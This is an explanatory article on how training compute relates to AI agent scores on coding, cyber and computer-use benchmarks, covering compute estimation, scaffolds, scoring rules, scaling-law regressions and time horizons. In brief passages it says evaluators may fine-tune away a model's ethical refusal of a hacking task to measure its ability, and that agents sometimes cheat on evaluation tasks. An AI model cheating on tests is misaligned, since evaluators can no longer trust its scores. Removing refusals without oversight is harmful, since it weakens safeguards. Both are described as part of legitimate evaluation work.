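# How training compute relates to AI scores on agentic, cyber and computer-use benchmarks

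## Training compute, agents and what a benchmark score measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. This also holds, but more loosely, when the model works as an agent that has to repair software, break into a deliberately vulnerable server or operate a desktop computer, partly because developers get more out of some training runs than out of others of the same size. The people who run the benchmark also affect scores by choosing how long the agent may work, what tools it has and how many attempts count.

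### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The standard estimate of training compute needs only two inputs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. *Estimation*, the methods page for research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, explains the factor of six. To predict the next token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so this "forward pass" takes about 2 × N operations per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 × N, for a total of about 6 × N.

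Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a convenient example, because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, but this is a weak check because Meta may well have used the same formula. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should be the number active per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows that convention in its table of estimates.

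Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Outsiders usually have to guess the last factor (30–50% is typical for large runs), so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. The two methods can give very different results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute, with eight unnamed models as examples. For one of them, with a billion parameters, the hardware method gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula 6 × N × D would give the same figure only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest amount given for any other model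 on the list. Either the chips ran far below the 50% that the Commission assumed, or they did work that the formula does not count.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula usually describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Success at this stage is usually measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text held back from training. Lower loss is better, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

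Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. For Llama 3, Meta fine-tuned the model on example answers and then on human preferences between answers, and it also added tool use. Newer models also go through long stretches of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check and training reinforces what worked. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, so leaving out post-training changed the total by only about 1%. But around September 2024 developers found ways to use much more post-training compute productively, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that it is growing tenfold every four months. This growth cannot last long, but it has already made post-training compute harder to leave out of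 the total. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

Estimates of a model's training compute can also omit compute spent on other models that helped train it. Developers often train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller models in the same family during post-training. By the formula, the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but some of its ability comes from a model that took fifty times as much.

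Google's Gemma 3 12B could appear at points about fourfold apart on the compute axis of a benchmark plot, depending on what is counted as training compute. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on predictable training, lists the model three times with identical benchmark results but different compute totals. The model's own training took 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the compute used to run a larger "teacher" model over the training text raises the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding the teacher's own training raises it to 5.80 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are consistent with Gemma 3 27B being the teacher.

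There is no naturally correct rule for what to count as a model's training compute. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that are not public, including samples the developer discards, but does not count the training of a parent model used in distillation. Epoch AI asks whether a larger model's training should count towards a smaller model that learns from its output, but does not answer the question.

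Training compute is even more uncertain for closed models. Even the estimates that Epoch AI marks "confident" have a 90% interval of a factor of three in each direction, and for "speculative" estimates, including GPT-4's, the factor is 31. Epoch AI inferred some estimates from the models' benchmark scores, and it warns against using those to study how benchmarks relate to compute because the argument would be circular.

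Two derived quantities are meant to express other improvements in terms of training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since a reference date. If a developer can now do with 10²⁵ FLOP what took 10²⁶ FLOP in the reference year, a 10²⁵ FLOP run has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match some other improvement, such as a new training method or a better tool.

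### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as a shell command, reads the result and chooses again, until it submits an answer or the software stops it. This software, called the scaffold, also supplies the prompts, the tools and any memory. Many scaffolds follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes reasoning before each action.

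*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives a typical example. It reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, a plain scaffold that passes the model's keystrokes to a terminal window and keeps the window open between turns. The agent solved 21 of 36 command-line tasks, or 58%. That score is for GPT-5.5 and Terminus 2 together, and by itself it doesn't show how the same model would do in another scaffold.

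Test-time compute is the computation that a model uses while working on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens that an agent may use on one attempt. These budgets can be very large because the model may read the same text many times. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript and the model rereads the whole transcript every time. After 60 turns the transcript is 120,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 3.7 million tokens.

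*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They allow between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, counting input, output and reasoning tokens together. Once the transcript passes 130,000 tokens, their scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, because a model can only take in so much text at once.

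Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance, including prompts, scaffolds, larger budgets and sometimes extra fine-tuning. For instance, a model that refuses a hacking exercise on ethical grounds scores zero, even if it could complete the exercise. A little fine-tuning may be enough to remove the refusal and reveal that ability.

### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its change must pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI helped build the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Reviewers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently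 and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These faulty problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, so a very high score partly reflects exposure to the answers.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line, such as compiling code, configuring a system or training a small model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a self-contained software environment, tests that check the result and a reference solution.

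Several of the security benchmarks use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which an agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Cybench has 40 of these tasks. AISI has its own suite, and McFadyen and colleagues used a version with 71 tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

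*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests agents on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which makes it hard to score by triggering a different bug.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. The agent has to steal data from a company's protected database, and evaluators score it by how many of the 32 steps it completes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

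OSWorld tests computer use with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and a file manager. The agent typically looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the machine's state to see whether the agent completed the task.

### Turning attempts into a score

Agents behave somewhat randomly, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts on a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

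The gap between pass@1 and pass@k depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 67%. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, both scores are 20%. Pass@k is suitable when something can identify the successful attempt, as a flag does in a CTF. It overstates how useful an agent is when the user would have to guess which of five answers was right.

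Feedback is also part of the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues tested one condition in which the agent was told after each submission whether it was correct and could try again, up to 999 times in a single attempt, and another in which it received no feedback. Both set-ups are reasonable, but "the agent solved the task" means something different in each.

A time horizon expresses a model's score as the time a skilled person would need for a task. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes such a person, fit a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter. A capability index instead combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model,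 as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

### What a score belongs to

For a given benchmark, then, a score belongs to a combination:

score = f(model, scaffold, token budget, scoring rule)

Training compute affects the score only through the first of these, which also depends on data, algorithms and post-training. The other three can change the score while training compute stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CyberGym, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of tasks without its "thinking" mode and on 22.0% with it, with the same training compute in both cases.

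A low score can therefore have several explanations. Suppose three agents score zero on a CTF task in which the flag sits in an encrypted file. The program that encrypted the file is available only as machine code, and it made the key from the time on the computer's clock. To solve the task, an agent must read the machine code with a disassembler (a tool that translates it into legible instructions), recognise that the key depends only on the time, and write a script that tries every second of the week in which the file was encrypted, 604,800 keys in all.

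The first agent reads the translated program but does not find the weakness. It tries common passwords, then submits a wrong answer with most of its budget unused. Its model lacks the ability to find the weakness, at least under this prompt, and more training might help.

The second agent spots the weakness and writes the script, but gets the time zone wrong. It reaches its limit of one million tokens halfway through finding the mistake. With two million, it would have captured the flag. AISI describes performance as a capability curve, which plots the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

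The third agent has no disassembler, because the evaluator left it out of the environment and cut off internet access. Its model could have done every other step. The obvious remedy is to install the tool, rather than to give the model more training of the same kind or more tokens.

These cases overlap more than the example suggests. A stronger model in the third agent's place might write its own crude disassembler, and in the second agent's place it might get the time zone right the first time and finish well within the limit. So extra training compute can sometimes make up for a small budget or a missing tool, and a larger budget or more tools can sometimes make up for a weaker model. To find the cause of a result, the evaluator has to rerun the task with one thing changed and the rest held fixed.

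## Predicting agent benchmark scores from training compute

Researchers usually estimate how scores depend on training compute by comparing existing models, because training models that differ only in compute is expensive, and nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5 with a tenth of the compute. They collect a score and a compute estimate for each model, fit a curve to the points (a regression), and use it to predict scores at other amounts of compute. The models also differ in data, post-training, age and scaffold, so the method works only if those differences average out or the researchers can adjust for them.

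### The S-shaped curve

A benchmark score has to stay between 0% and 100%, while compute can keep growing by factors of ten. A straight line through the scores would sooner or later leave that range. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

C is training compute, b determines how steeply the curve climbs, and a shifts it left or right. The floor is the score of a model with no relevant ability, and the ceiling is the highest possible score. Ho and colleagues note that the floor can be above 0%, since guessing gives 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and that the ceiling can be below 100%, since even a perfect model can lose points to mistakes in the benchmark.

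The mix of task difficulties in a benchmark is also a reason to expect some kind of S-shape, though not this exact formula. Most benchmarks have a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. If each task becomes solvable at roughly a certain level of compute, the score rises slowly while models can solve only the easy tasks, fastest as they start to solve the many tasks of medium difficulty, and slowly again when only the hardest remain.

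With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the formula can be rearranged into a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀ C

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. Suppose an agent scores 12% with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP and 27% with a model trained on 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half of a tenfold increase on the log scale. The log-odds are about −2 and −1, so b is 2 per tenfold increase. A model with ten times the second model's compute would have log-odds of −1 + 2 = 1, or a score of 73%. A straight line through the two raw scores would predict 57%.

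Further along the same curve, the predictions are:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Log-odds | Predicted score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | −4 | 2% | |
| 10²⁴ | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 10²⁵ | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 10²⁷ | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

So "how many points does a tenfold increase buy?" has no single answer, even for one benchmark and one recipe.

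Real slopes can be much shallower. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) covers two question-answering benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than chance, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that point, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was 17 points, but the models were scattered much more widely around the trend.

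### Observational scaling laws

The cleanest way to find a curve that predicts scores from compute is to train several models of different sizes with the same recipe. Few researchers can afford that, and a published model family typically has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead pooled many families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They assumed that a small number of underlying capabilities determine a model's score on any task, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

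To find the capabilities, the researchers took 77 pretrained models from 21 families and their scores on eight standard benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and short programming problems. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the variation that remains. The first component, PC-1, was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

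The model then has two equations, in which S stands for a model's capabilities (its values on the three components) and f for its family:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

log-odds of the task score = β × S + α

Only the equation for S depends on the model family. Within one family, substituting S into the second equation recovers the sigmoid in log compute. Because θ and ν differ between families, the same compute can give quite different scores. Ruan and colleagues checked the link to compute for models whose parameter and training token counts they knew, and found that PC-1 rose almost linearly with log compute within each family (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

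This also lets compute serve as a unit of capability. If a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute to match a given model, Ruan and colleagues assign the given model 10²⁴ "Llama-2-equivalent" FLOP, however much compute its own training used. This is similar to effective compute, but the reference point is a model family instead of a date.

For agents, they used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of assorted agent tasks. They fitted the second equation to weaker models and held back the top tenth, which was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, even though the held-back models scored more than 10 points above any model used in the fit. Scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, had a large weight in both predictions.

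That is an impressive extrapolation, but it rests on three held-out scores from two models. It predicted agent scores from other benchmark scores, not from training compute, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed. The link from compute to capabilities was tested separately, on open models, and the two accuracies can't simply be multiplied.

When Ruan and colleagues compared the two predictors directly, training FLOP predicted strong models' scores much less well than the principal components did. They used four tasks, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, on which earlier researchers had reported that ability appears suddenly at a certain scale. With enough models, the jump turned out to be a steep but smooth sigmoid, and a curve fitted to weak models using the principal components predicted the strong ones well. Compute probably did worse because model families differ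 in how much capability they gain from each FLOP, as the equations assume. The researchers registered their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for these tasks held up.

### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to harder agent benchmarks, in work summarised by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They compared six methods, combining two inputs with three routes to a benchmark score. The input is either log training compute or the model's release date. The one-step route predicts the benchmark score directly from the input. The two-step routes first predict a general measure of capability, either PC-1 or an Elo rating, and then use it to predict the benchmark score. The Elo rating works as it does in chess, with people's votes on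 which of two models gave the better answer taking the place of games.

They backtested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. For the actual forecasts, they chose a two-step method that had been competitive in these tests. It predicts Elo from release date and then the benchmark score from Elo, without using training compute. This is sensible for frontier models, since every released model has a date and very few have a published compute figure, but it means the best-known forecast of this kind provides little direct evidence about compute.

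The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They expected general-purpose agents with little elicitation to solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, and state-of-the-art agents to solve 87%. On the example curve above, closing that 33-point gap would take about seven times as much training compute. The approach left out the recent growth in test-time compute, so some members of the team thought the forecasts were too conservative.

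Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 80.9% as the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The high forecast was therefore 6 points too high, and the worry about conservatism was misplaced for this benchmark. A six-point error matters more near the top of an S-curve. Here, the best agent failed on 19% of the problems, nearly half again as many as the predicted 13%. The best reported score comes from whichever agent did best, so it doesn't test the low forecast, which assumed a plain scaffold. Testing that forecast would require running the new models in a similar scaffold.

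The Epoch AI post is mainly about an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the same date. The survey covered OSWorld and the other two benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues forecast, Cybench and RE-Bench, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts, and scores can go above 1.

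| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after OpenAI announced o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the human forecasters and the regression made almost the same forecast, and both were too high. One possible explanation is that the benchmark's ceiling is below 100%. The post questioned this, citing estimates that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, but OpenAI's later review put the share at about a sixth. Models can exceed the ceiling by passing faulty problems from memory, but a sigmoid that assumes a ceiling of 100% will still tend to overshoot on a benchmark like this.

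The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard. Others expected developers not to publish high scores on a hacking benchmark, which would have lowered the best reported score regardless of what the models could do. The RE-Bench result looks almost perfect, but it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have done better.

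### The best scores attainable at a given compute

An average over existing models mixes good training runs with poor ones, but someone with a fixed compute budget may care more about what a competent team could achieve with it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore fitted a sigmoid to the upper edge of the scores. They used about 5,000 existing results from open-weight models and added more than 2,000 of their own. Many of these models are fine-tuned versions of a shared base model, and the compute figure for each is its base model's pretraining compute.

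The curve is meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. An ordinary regression penalises a miss equally in both directions and so runs through the middle of the points. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty close to this one instead:

- 0.98 × the distance, for a model above the curve
- 0.02 × the distance, for a model below it

Raising the curve by a small amount reduces the penalty for each model above it by 0.98 times that amount and increases the penalty for each model below it by 0.02 times that amount. The two effects balance when 98% of models are below the curve, or 49 for every one above it.

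Zhang and colleagues had a good reason not to use the single best model at each level of training compute. A curve through the top scores would have followed one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. The gap probably comes from training on the test or something close to it, though they did not investigate the cause.

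To see whether the boundary was stable, they divided the leaderboard results into four periods. The last three periods each covered three months, and the final one ended in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period's results and counted how many models in the next period fell below it. The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
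|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test only ran from one quarter to the next, but the boundary also held for most tasks when Zhang and colleagues evaluated extra models released up to March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception.

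Zhang and colleagues also tried a flat line that ignores compute. In the next period, the flat line's coverage was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid, and its prediction penalty was about a quarter higher. Compute clearly improves the predictions, but a good part of their apparent reliability comes from the best scores not changing much in three months.

None of the six benchmarks involves an agent, so their stability may not extend to agent benchmarks. The mathematics result seems more relevant. Pretrained models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro before any post-training, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they start well below it, and post-training raises their scores to it. Agents also depend heavily on post-training, since a pretrained model has trouble following complex instructions or working through many turns. If agent benchmarks behave like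 mathematics, a boundary fitted this year will be too low next year.

In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute. Newer small models have often trained on far more text, so some of the rise comes from additional compute.

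### Predicting from the base model's other scores

Two-step methods assume that a model that does well on ordinary benchmarks will also do well on agent tasks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this assumption by comparing the scores of pretrained base models on ordinary benchmarks with the scores of their post-trained versions on agent benchmarks. Developers would like to know during pretraining whether a model will make a good agent.

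Scores on ordinary benchmarks were only weakly linked to scores on agent benchmarks. Six base models with nearly the same score (86–88%) on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92%, but all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Across several ordinary and agent benchmarks, most of the correlations between the two types were negative.

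Qin and colleagues then built a test that base models can take but that is closer to an agent's work. They collected records of successful attempts at agent tasks, called trajectories, and turned them into questions. For example, the model is given a bug report and the first several steps of a successful repair, and has to pick the most sensible next step from a list or write the next command. Other questions ask it to find the faulty lines of code or choose a plan for installing a program. The test has 3,727 questions about software engineering and 2,255 about researching a topic on the web. Scores on both sets correlated positively, and much more strongly, with later scores on SWE-bench Verified.

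The range of models probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of Ruan and colleagues, who predicted agent scores very well from ordinary benchmarks. Their models ranged from weak open models to GPT-4, and over such a wide range almost any two measures of ability will rise together. Nearly all the models Qin and colleagues compared were strong, and most of their MMLU and GSM8K scores lay between 80% and 90%. Within that narrow band, a two-point difference on MMLU may be mostly noise, while differences in post-training are no smaller. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore separate weak agents from strong ones but are not much use for ranking the strong ones.

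Some of the new test's software questions come from SWE-bench Lite, which shares a parent benchmark with SWE-bench Verified, so a model trained on those code repositories could do well on both. This overlap can't fully explain the correlation, because the web-research questions come from elsewhere and also correlated strongly. However, the number of models was small, since many developers don't release their base models. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Qin and colleagues note that models of similar size can score very differently. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B averaged 24.3%. They attribute such gaps mainly to training data chosen with agents in mind, but they did not hold the amount of training fixed.

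For finished models, a short agent task may be a better predictor than a question-answering test. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. One adaptability test correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three others at more than 0.8. One of their tests takes only about 10 steps but correlated strongly with tests that take hundreds. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and the highest correlation probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, because there were several candidate tests to choose from.

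### Compute and release date rise together

A regression on training compute alone can predict scores well and still overstate the effect of compute, because it attributes to compute some of the gains from better algorithms, data and post-training. Newer models tend to have these improvements as well as more compute. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models with the same compute on both benchmarks he analyzed.

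The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the log-odds of success depend on both compute and time:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀ C + c × t

Here t is the release date in years, and c is the yearly gain from better methods at fixed compute. If compute grows steadily by g factors of ten per year, a regression on compute alone will give a slope of b + c/g instead of b. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and g = 0.6 (fourfold growth per year), the fitted slope is about 1.8. If a developer's current agent scores 50%, the fitted curve predicts 86% with ten times the compute. If the developer uses the extra compute today, with today's methods, the score will be 73%. The other 13 points come from improvements in methods over the 20 months that compute normally takes to grow tenfold.

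A regression on release date has the reverse problem, because it counts the effect of growing compute as an effect of time. In this example it would give a gain of 1.1 per year, of which 0.6 comes from growing compute. Its forecasts would be good while both trends continued, but bad if a chip shortage or regulation stopped compute from growing.

One remedy is to include both compute and release date in the regression, but this works only if the data include enough models that break the pattern, such as recent models with little compute or old ones with a lot. Another is to compare models within a family, which share a recipe and roughly a release date. The within-family lines of Ruan and colleagues are therefore better evidence about compute than any trend across the whole field. But each line has only three to five models, and distillation within a family, as with Llama 3.1, can also flatten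 the line by raising the smallest models' scores.

Missing and inaccurate compute figures also make scores harder to predict. Denain's trends leave out many top models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The models with known compute are mostly open, and a curve fitted to them may not describe the closed models that lead most agent benchmarks.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make compute look less important than it is. If the errors behave like random noise, they shrink the fitted slope by the factor V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E is the variance of the errors. If true log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 1, the slope would shrink by about 8% with Epoch AI's "confident" estimates, whose 90% interval is a factor of three each way, and by about 45% with its "speculative" estimates, whose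 interval is a factor of 31 each way. Release dates bias the slope in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

The scores also have inconsistencies. Ho and colleagues point out that when Epoch AI collects results from outside sources, models on the same benchmark generally don't have the same scaffold. If developers improve their scaffolds every year, the newest models will have both the most compute and the best scaffolds, and the regression will again attribute the whole gain to compute. Even scores from one evaluator may not be comparable over time. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before the upgrade aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

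A uniform set-up removes this problem. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, uses one to compare models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers have been moving to it because the best models are close to the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified, where more training compute can hardly change the score. But a single scaffold may suit some models better than others, and its results are closer to the low-elicitation forecast than to the high-elicitation one.

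## Training compute and the length of tasks agents can finish

Once the best agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, percentage scores no longer distinguish them. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, instead reports time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can finish by how long those tasks take skilled humans. These range from a few seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to many hours for 2026 models. Training compute also grew by many orders of magnitude in that period, so researchers can compare the two trends.

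### From success rates to a time horizon

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Each agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and check whether the agent had enough tokens, since the token budget also affects the result.

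METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left-hand side is zero, so:

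50% horizon = 2^(α/β) minutes

If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, so log₂ t = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 4.7, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

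### A measure without a ceiling

The same improvement in a model can look small on a percentage scale and large on a time horizon. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, illustrate this with a simple mechanism. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent fails each step with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. If the failures are independent, the longest task that the agent completes with probability q has this many steps:

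n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

An agent that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, and halving it again raises it to 277. On a benchmark of ten-step tasks, the same two improvements would raise the score from 90% to 95% and then to 98%.

If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, the horizon H rises as a power of it:

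H = k × C^γ

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope γ. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor from any starting point, which is not true on an S-curve. With γ = 0.5, the factor is about 3.2.

The mechanism explains the shape of the relation better than its size. Fogelson and colleagues use the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with compute, to estimate that halving the error rate would take about 90 times as much training compute. Doubling the horizon would then also take about 90 times as much, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.15. Measured slopes are at least three times as steep. The mechanism also does not account for agents' ability to notice and undo mistakes.

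### Why slower compute growth could slow everything

What would happen to time horizons if compute stopped growing so fast? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer this with a model that starts from effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms, and F is some smooth function. If g stands for a quantity's growth rate (the yearly change in its logarithm), the horizon grows at:

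g_H = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. At this stage, γ could still vary with the amount of compute.

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find them by running experiments, which also need compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × E^λ

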